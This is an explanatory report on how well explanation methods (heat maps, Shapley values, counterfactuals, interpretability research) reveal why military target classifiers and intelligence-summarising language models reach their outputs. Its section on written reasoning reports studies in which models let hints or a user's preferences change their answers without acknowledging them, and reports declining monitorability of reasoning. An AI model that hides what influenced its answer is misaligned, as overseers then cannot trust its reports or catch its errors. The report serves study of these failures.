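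LIME's figures depend heavily on the weights. If LIME uses only the full picture and the three copies with one thing hidden, the figures for the antenna, vehicles and fence become 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10. These match the four scores exactly, but they imply a score of −0.20 for a building with none of the three. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such fits to Newtonian physics, which works well within a range and fails outside it. They argue that a simplified model can mislead people who don't know where it stops being accurate.

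### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to the building, the analyst reveals the antenna, vehicles and fence one at a time and notes how much each one raises the score. The rise depends on the order. The antenna adds 0.20 to an empty picture but 0.40 if the vehicles are already there. The Shapley value is a thing's average contribution over every possible order:

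| Order | Antenna | Vehicles | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, V, F | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, F, V | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| V, A, F | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| V, F, A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| F, A, V | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| F, V, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.05** |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

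$N$ is the set of all the things, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out thing $i$, $v(S)$ is the score when only $S$ is visible, and $|S|$ is the number of things in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the things in $S$ come before $i$. For the antenna, the four possible groups give $\tfrac13(0.20)+\tfrac16(0.40)+\tfrac16(0.20)+\tfrac13(0.40)=0.30$.

The three shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. They happen to match the equal-weight LIME fit, but with other scores they might not. Testing three things takes only eight runs of the classifier, but 20 patches would take more than a million, so in practice programs sample the orders instead of trying them all.

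An officer can tell from these shares that the vehicles mattered most to the score, but not whether they are school buses or how old the image is.

### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If a unit lists every building that scores 0.60 or more, hiding the antenna would have kept this building off the list by lowering its score to 0.50. Hiding the vehicles would also have kept it off, with a score of 0.30, but hiding the fence would have left it on the list at 0.80. An officer can use this to decide what to check. If the antenna turns out to be a television aerial, there is no longer a basis for flagging the building.

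*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) traces the idea in machine learning to Wachter and colleagues, whose method needs no access to the model's insides. In its usual form, the search balances two aims:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The changed input $x'$ should bring the score close to the desired value $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Searching for such an input works well for a table of facts about a person. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that with photographs, ordinary gradient searches tend to find pixel changes that nobody can see but that swing the result. An explanation based on such changes would be accurate about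 the network but useless to an officer.

Researchers therefore restrict which changes count. Goldwasser and Hooker alter the image's compressed representation in a generative model, a network that produces pictures, so that the changed image still looks real. They tested this on handwritten digits and celebrity faces. Methods like those in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) replace regions of the picture with regions from another. In the headquarters example, such a method might paste in a bare roof from a building that the classifier does not classify as a target.

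### Concepts and similar cases

An analyst may want to know whether camouflage netting in general makes the classifier more likely to report a military vehicle. Been Kim and colleagues at Google published a method for this in 2018. The analyst collects pictures with netting and pictures without it, runs them through the network and records the numbers $h$ at one of its layers. A simple program then finds the direction $v_C$ in those numbers that best separates the two sets. The last step is to check, for each picture of a military vehicle, whether a small move in that direction raises the score:

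$$S_C(x)=\nabla_h z_k(h)\cdot v_C$$

If the result is positive for 80 out of 100 vehicle pictures, netting usually raises the score. This describes how the classifier behaves across a whole category, which may be more useful to a testing centre than to someone reviewing one strike. The method only covers concepts that someone thought to test.

Radar specialists can use concepts from physics to explain a classifier's output. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) presents a method that converts a radar classifier's internal features into scattering centres, the points on an object that send back strong echoes. The output then becomes a weighted sum of components with a physical meaning. The method performed well on four benchmark data sets, but an explanation such as "a strong echo from this corner" suits a radar engineer, and most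 officers would need someone to interpret it.

Explanations by similar examples need the least interpretation. The trained network turns each picture into a row of numbers, and software can search the training data for the pictures with the closest rows. This can reveal labelling errors that a heat map of the building would not show. For example, an analyst reviewing a "weapons depot" might find that its closest matches are all agricultural warehouses in another country that someone labelled as depots years ago.

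### Vehicles in radar images

The best-studied military case is recognizing vehicles in images from synthetic-aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have used MSTAR to measure progress. It is a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time, but explanation methods have raised serious doubts about how they do it.

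In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and used Shapley values to divide credit for the classification among the three regions. When they hid a region, they filled it with faint noise, because plain black would have looked like shadow. Across eight networks, the ground got between 27% and 50% of the credit. The most accurate network identified 98.2% of the test vehicles, but the ground got 50% of the credit and the vehicle only 27%.

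The images were all taken on flat grassland, but the grass differed between vehicle types, perhaps in height, density or wetness, and the test images came from similar scenes. A network could therefore learn to identify a vehicle partly by the grass around it. When Li and colleagues evened out the ground's brightness relative to the vehicle, the ground contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks still used its texture.

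Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of each MSTAR image to remove the vehicle, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery, the figure was 63%, against 2.5% for guessing.

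Shaya trained a new network on the blacked-out images, so these results show how much the background reveals about the target, not how much a network relies on the background when the vehicle is also visible. Li's Shapley values and Shaya's test with a change of scenery are better evidence of that reliance. Networks trained on sandstone and bare soil were 97% accurate on held-out images from those scenes but only 23% accurate around factories, towns and woods. Networks trained and tested on the vehicle alone were 31% accurate in the new places. The full-image networks did worse despite having more information, which is hard to explain unless they relied on the background. An army makes the same kind of change when it trains a classifier on its own ranges and flies it over a foreign city.

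Pretraining on radar data did not reduce reliance on what surrounds the vehicle. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and the ordinary network both scored 99% on the standard test, which uses complete MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79%, six points higher than the ordinary network.

These findings also affect how to judge heat maps. Shaya cites an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing, in which Grad-CAM showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the ground for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six heat-map methods on another set of radar images. It criticises Grad-CAM for sometimes highlighting the background and proposes a method whose maps fit closely around the target. But if the network uses the background, a map that highlights the background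 is accurate, and one that always highlights the target would give an officer false confidence in the network.

A drone photograph can contain dozens of objects, and ordinary LIME mixes up the evidence for all of them. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) adapts the method for pictures of harbour seals. It gives more weight to regions near the seal being explained and tracks the box around that seal across altered copies of the image by measuring how far the boxes overlap. This consistently gave better explanations for individual seals than standard LIME. *On Thin Ice* (2025) combines similar changes to LIME with heat maps for small or half-hidden animals. The same techniques could be applied to lorries in a car park, though a town is a more confusing background than a seal colony.

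### Reading the network itself

All these methods can show that a network responded to the grass without showing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps themselves. They look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that stand for something, and circuits, which are groups of features linked by weights. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a car detector in InceptionV1, an early network for classifying photographs. It combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, which is close to how an analyst would justify the label.

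Many neurons, the network's smallest units, were hard to interpret because they seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to store them in overlapping combinations. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to study, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for other units.

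A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite the internal numbers $h$ of the first as a much longer list $s$ in which nearly every entry is zero:

$$s=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}s+b$$

The encoder produces the list using weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, an offset $b$ and a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ turn the list back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept. Anthropic's team found entries for DNA sequences and legal language in a small language model.

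Researchers have since tried sparse autoencoders on image models, with mixed results. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the entries for "striped" switched on. Longer lists matched people's descriptions of the pictures better but tended to respond less reliably to the change. None of the other measures they tried reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from ones with random weights.

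Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model use captions of image patches to guess what each entry stood for, and then predict from that guess where the entry would be active. They checked this measure of readability against human judgements. The established measures did not agree with it or with one another. An army that bought a classifier as "interpretable" because of its score on one of those measures would therefore know little about the classifier.

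In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata challenges the reason for using autoencoders at all, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the original examples. According to the essay, ordinary design faults made InceptionV1's late layers unreadable. With improvements that later networks use anyway, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron had been responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

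This is the most encouraging result for target classifiers because it concerns a network that sorts pictures. But it covers only one family of networks, trained on everyday photographs, and someone would have to repeat the work on a radar classifier. Even a readable network could turn out to have neurons that respond to wet grass. Discovering that would be useful, and much more specific than learning that "the ground" received a share of the credit.

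The rest of the 2026 evidence on neurons comes from language models, which summarise reports in systems such as Maven but work differently from image classifiers. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks that about 90% of neurons in one such model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already traced circuits through single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and found that these circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features.

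Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), published through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responded to two subjects that seem unrelated from the inputs alone, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the name "John" to the output in both cases.

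In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model's specialised sections, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing two similar passages, such as two reports about the same village.

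Sceptics dispute several parts of this case. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, although these make up a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

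The number of surviving neurons matters more to an investigator than their share. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the surviving 7.8% is 320 neurons in each layer for every word or word fragment. If each neuron has a clear description, the full account of a three-sentence intelligence summary still has many thousands of entries, and somebody has to choose which ones to show.

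One objection to autoencoders is that they assume a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's internal numbers. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. A label that is accurate for a direction at one strength may therefore be wrong at another.

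Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), it now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. This includes forensic investigations, in which researchers examine a model's internal activity to find out why it took a particular unwanted action.

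## Why can an explanation of a classifier be wrong?

Staff can often discover a wrong label by looking at the building again. A wrong explanation is harder to detect because nobody has an independent record of what made the network produce its score. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. They set up cases where they know what a faithful explanation would look like, or at least what it could not look like.

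### Heat maps of ruined networks

A heat map should change when the network loses everything it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test several methods of making heat maps. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. At each stage they made new heat maps for the same pictures, including one of a junco, a small bird.

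Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the learned weights disappeared, but two popular refinements, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still outlined the bird when none were left. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives a much crisper picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

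With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the credits, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost immediately. The bird remained visible partly because the formula multiplies the average slope for each pixel by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, that difference is the photograph itself.

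Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training pictures. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of a handwritten digit that an analyst would find plausible. An analyst who sees a lorry neatly outlined may conclude that the network recognised it, but the same outline might appear for a network that had learned nothing about lorries.

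*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, most maps will highlight that object, whether or not the network has learned anything. The study therefore put two objects in each picture and trained one network to identify the first and another to identify the second. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The 2018 experiments are therefore good evidence that a convincing map proves little, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is useless.

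*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists cases in which many other methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of a random language model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

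The paper's remedy is to also run each method on a randomised copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds. On simple classifiers of that kind, this eliminated some of the findings and made others much weaker.

### When methods disagree

Methods that pass such checks can still contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to the same outputs of the same models. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. Another model predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend, and for some defendants most pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders.

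For photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the parts they scored. LIME and a Shapley method scored whole patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

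When several attribution methods agree on which patches matter, the agreement may come from their shared assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attribution methods tend to give similar results if they satisfy the usual mathematical requirements, such as that the credits add up to the model's output. Two such methods that agree are therefore not fully independent evidence that an explanation is right.

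Practitioners have no established way to settle these disagreements. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered them. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A targeting cell with six methods could end up using the one whose maps look most convincing, even if everyone involved is honest.

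### A radar dish or a launcher

Two explanation methods can disagree even if neither has made a mistake. Suppose a classifier scores a site 1 for "air-defence position" if it detects a radar dish, a missile launcher or both, and 0 otherwise. An analyst asks how much each object contributed to the score for a picture that contains both.

The leave-one-out method hides one object at a time and records how far the score drops. Writing $v$ for the score when only the listed objects are visible, the credit for the dish ($D$) is

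$$v(D,L)-v(L)=1-1=0$$

and the credit for the launcher ($L$) is zero for the same reason. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the analyst could reveal the objects. The dish adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is

$$\phi_D=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12$$

and the launcher also gets one half.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out tests whether the flag would have disappeared without the dish, and it would not have. Shapley values divide the score according to a fairness rule. If staff then discover that the "launcher" is a crane, the dish becomes the only basis for the flag, and the score stays at 1. Someone relying on the leave-one-out zeros might wrongly conclude that neither object matters, and someone relying on the Shapley halves might wrongly expect the score to drop by half.

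Each method also fails to distinguish between classifiers that behave very differently:

| The classifier flags a site if it sees | Leave-one-out credit (dish, launcher) | Shapley credit (dish, launcher) |
|---|---|---|
| either object | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| both objects together | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| anything at all | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An analyst cannot tell from Shapley values whether the classifier flags a field only when both objects are present or when either one is. Leave-one-out gives the same result for a classifier that requires either object as for one that flags even an empty field. To tell these three cases apart, the analyst could run the classifier on four copies of the image, showing both objects, only the dish, only the launcher, and neither. An officer could read the results without learning any theory.

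*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where any one of several causes would be sufficient. Overdetermination also occurs inside networks: when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate, so the component appears to have had no effect.

### What the theorems rule out

The identical Shapley values for the "either" and "both" classifiers are a small example of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated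 gradients have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about; an all-black picture, for example, is usually outside it. The family of possible models must include models that behave one way in that neighbourhood and quite differently outside it, as the family of ordinary neural networks does.

Suppose a user sees only the credits and must decide whether the score rises or falls as some feature increases. Under these conditions, every rule for deciding obeys

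$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a falling score, and specificity is the rate at which it detects a rising one, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

For example, suppose a classifier's only input is the brightness of one pixel. It gives a score of 0.2 to the black baseline and 0.7 to the real pixel, which has a brightness of 0.8. Completeness requires the credit to equal the difference between these scores, 0.5, whatever the score does in between. In one network the score may still be rising at a brightness of 0.8, while in another it may have peaked at 0.6 and be falling. Making the pixel slightly brighter would then raise the score in the first network and lower it in the second, even though the credit is +0.5 in both.

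The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that Shapley values mislead people about any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight public datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in the network's output with what the credits had implied. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying which features the network was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on photographs. The photograph tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weak evidence about credit for a whole lorry.

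They recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model many times on inputs altered for that purpose. The four copies of the air-defence picture are a simple example.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to more methods and identifies conditions under which explanations are informative. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the output alone does. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any smooth function. Shapley values are not informative for decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. Collecting several explanations doesn't solve the problem.

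The same methods become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose the score is 0.9 and its slope for some feature is −0.5. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, the user can't predict the score after the feature has increased by 0.2. But if engineers have established that the slope never changes by more than $K=1$ per unit, then

$$\big|f(x+0.2)-(0.9-0.5\times0.2)\big|\le\tfrac12K(0.2)^2=0.02$$

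so the new score must lie between 0.78 and 0.82. The theorems cover tables of data and leave image classifiers to future work. If the principle carries over, a supplier would have to provide a guarantee about the stability of the classifier along with each explanation.

Explanations can also change when a classifier is retrained. Radar dishes and launchers tend to stand at the same sites, so either is almost as good a clue as the other. If engineers train a classifier twice on the same pictures, starting from different random weights, one version may rely mainly on the dish and the other on the launcher, with equal accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that in such a case no ranking of the features can be faithful to each version, stable under retraining, and complete (never declaring a tie). A faithful ranking has to put the dish first for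 one version and the launcher first for the other, so it changes with retraining. They checked the proof with the program Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

The proposed solution is to average the importance scores over at least 25 separately trained models and report ties where the order isn't clear. This is a sensible way to find which clues the data contain. But an investigator needs to know what the classifier relied on when it flagged this site, and averaging its scores with those of at least 24 models that nobody deployed hides that information.

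Honest engineers can run into all these problems, and builders can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Günther and colleagues point out.

### Accurate explanations that don't help

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be no use to the person deciding on a strike. Software computes a post-hoc explanation $e$ from the model $f$ and the input $x$:

$$e=E(f,x)$$

Suppose the input is a six-year-old satellite photograph, and nothing in the pixels reveals its age. The score and the explanation would be the same if identical pixels had been captured this morning. The explanation might correctly highlight rocket crates that someone removed five years ago, and a more faithful method would highlight the same crates. Filing the photograph under the wrong coordinates wouldn't change the explanation either, because the classifier never uses coordinates.

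Errors in the training labels stay hidden in the same way. If staff had labelled fertiliser stores as weapons depots, a faithful heat map of a new fertiliser store might highlight its loading bays and roof vents. An officer who expects depots to have these features could well find the map convincing.

An explanation can also accurately describe a bad inference. Suppose a system gives a man a high score for "combatant" because he visited four houses in one day and often calls strangers. Those may be exactly the reasons for the score, but a plumber might do the same things, so someone still has to judge whether the reasons are good. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

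### Finding faults in testing

Engineers have had success with these methods. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps for a classifier that recognised horses, and found that it was responding to a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted this text onto a picture of a car, the classifier identified the car as a horse.

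Grad-CAM and Shapley values exposed the same kind of fault in the radar classifiers that relied on the grass around the vehicles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticizes interpretability methods but accepts that they can uncover critical failures.

These successes are consistent with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which attributions were close to useless for finding features that affect the score. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to judge single pixels from the attributions alone. Lapuschkin's team used heat maps only to form a hypothesis, after seeing the same patch of text highlighted in many photographs, and then tested it by changing a picture.

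Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations less of a problem when people use them for debugging or exploring data than in legal or safety-critical settings. Mittelstadt and colleagues think approximate explanations can be extremely useful to technicians who know where they are unreliable. If a heat map misleads an engineer, a follow-up experiment will probably reveal the error, though the experiment takes time. An officer who sees the same heat map for a flagged building may treat it as a reason to approve the strike, and may have no time for an experiment.

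### The reasons that language models write

The language models that summarise intelligence in systems such as Maven can generate explanations of their output in plain English. Many generate a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. These steps are more text from the same network, although they resemble an officer's account of a decision. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no particular reason why they must match the process that produced the answer.

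In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Newer measurements show higher rates of acknowledgement, but still many omissions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints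 claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

Models often acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. An officer usually reads only the finished summary. Even one who asks for the reasoning may get an abridged version, because the makers of many leading commercial models don't show customers the full text.

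The exact percentages are uncertain because they vary between tests and scoring methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the scoring more lenient. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, with overall results that differed by 12.9 percentage points, and argued that faithfulness is not a single objective number. Under the most lenient method, about one case in six still contained no acknowledgement of the hint.

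In these tests the hint is part of the question, whereas a decision-support system gets much of its material from databases and message archives. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 models questions on contested issues, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the output of a software tool.

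All 15 models were less likely to say they were adapting their answer when the evidence of the user's preference came through a tool rather than in the user's message, and also when it was raw material. Among answers that followed the preference, the rate of disclosure was 8 to 77 percentage points lower with the tool than with the message. If these results carry over, a model that retrieves messages in which a colonel makes clear which site he wants to hit might favour that site and omit the colonel from its reasons. This has not been tested, because the experiment covered opinions, not intelligence reports.

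Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed evidence in the user's message without saying so. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for adapted answers. Given one adapted and one unadapted answer, it would rate the adapted one as more suspicious about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Access to the written reasoning made no detectable difference when the evidence had come through a tool.

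Some researchers think hint tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that many of the reasoning texts that hint tests label unfaithful count as faithful under other tests, including more than half of them for some models. When the models could write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even if those steps never mention it.

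*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation group METR, argues that a model's written reasoning is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. It suggests that a model uses the scratchpad for tasks that need planning or keeping track of many steps, and that the text can be informative there even if it leaves things out. That is a reasonable defence of written reasoning for a task such as scheduling aircraft for a series of strikes. It is weaker for a summary of forty reports, because a model may be able to omit one without writing down any step that an investigator could find.

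Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning.

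## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation protects people only if it helps someone notice a wrong recommendation. Researchers can test whether explanations do this without working out what happens inside the network. They show explanations to some people and not to others, then count how many wrong recommendations each group accepts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject sound advice because it came from a machine. A useful explanation would reduce both. On average, the explanations researchers have tested so far do little to reduce either, and some make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

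### DARPA's programme

The US military paid for much of the early work. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as AI whose decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust is a demanding standard because it has to fall when the system is wrong.

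*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out ways to measure whether explanations work. Independent judges can rate whether an explanation is clear, and users can rate whether it satisfies them. Researchers can also test whether users have a correct mental model of how the system works, whether they rely on the system when they should, and whether person and system together do the job better. Hoffman and colleagues expected each of these to lead to the next, with good explanations producing good mental models and, in turn, good performance.

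Whether people find an explanation satisfying is much easier to measure than whether it helps them catch a mistake. To check their satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Eight volunteers gave the good ones an average score of about 43 and the bad ones 30. So people can probably tell a thorough explanation from a sloppy one, but a thorough explanation of a wrong label might still fool them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) later sorted 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or how well people and AI performed together, and only the last of these shows whether anyone caught a mistake.

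*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one DARPA team's main user study. Participants played a version of the computer game StarCraft II on their own, then with AI helpers, and then with AI helpers whose behaviour the software explained. The team had to overcome "impressively wrong mental models" of what the helpers could do, and found that people with better mental models worked better with the helpers. This is encouraging, but knowing a helper's general strengths and weaknesses is a different skill from spotting one wrong answer.

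### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually far more accurate than the people in the many early experiments that seemed to show explanations improving decisions. In one, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to accept the AI's answer would look like a success in such an experiment, even though the AI alone would have been more accurate.

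Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI that was about as good as the participants. The 1,626 online workers they recruited either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers and found out after each review whether they had been right.

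On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No type of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher chose the words by hand.

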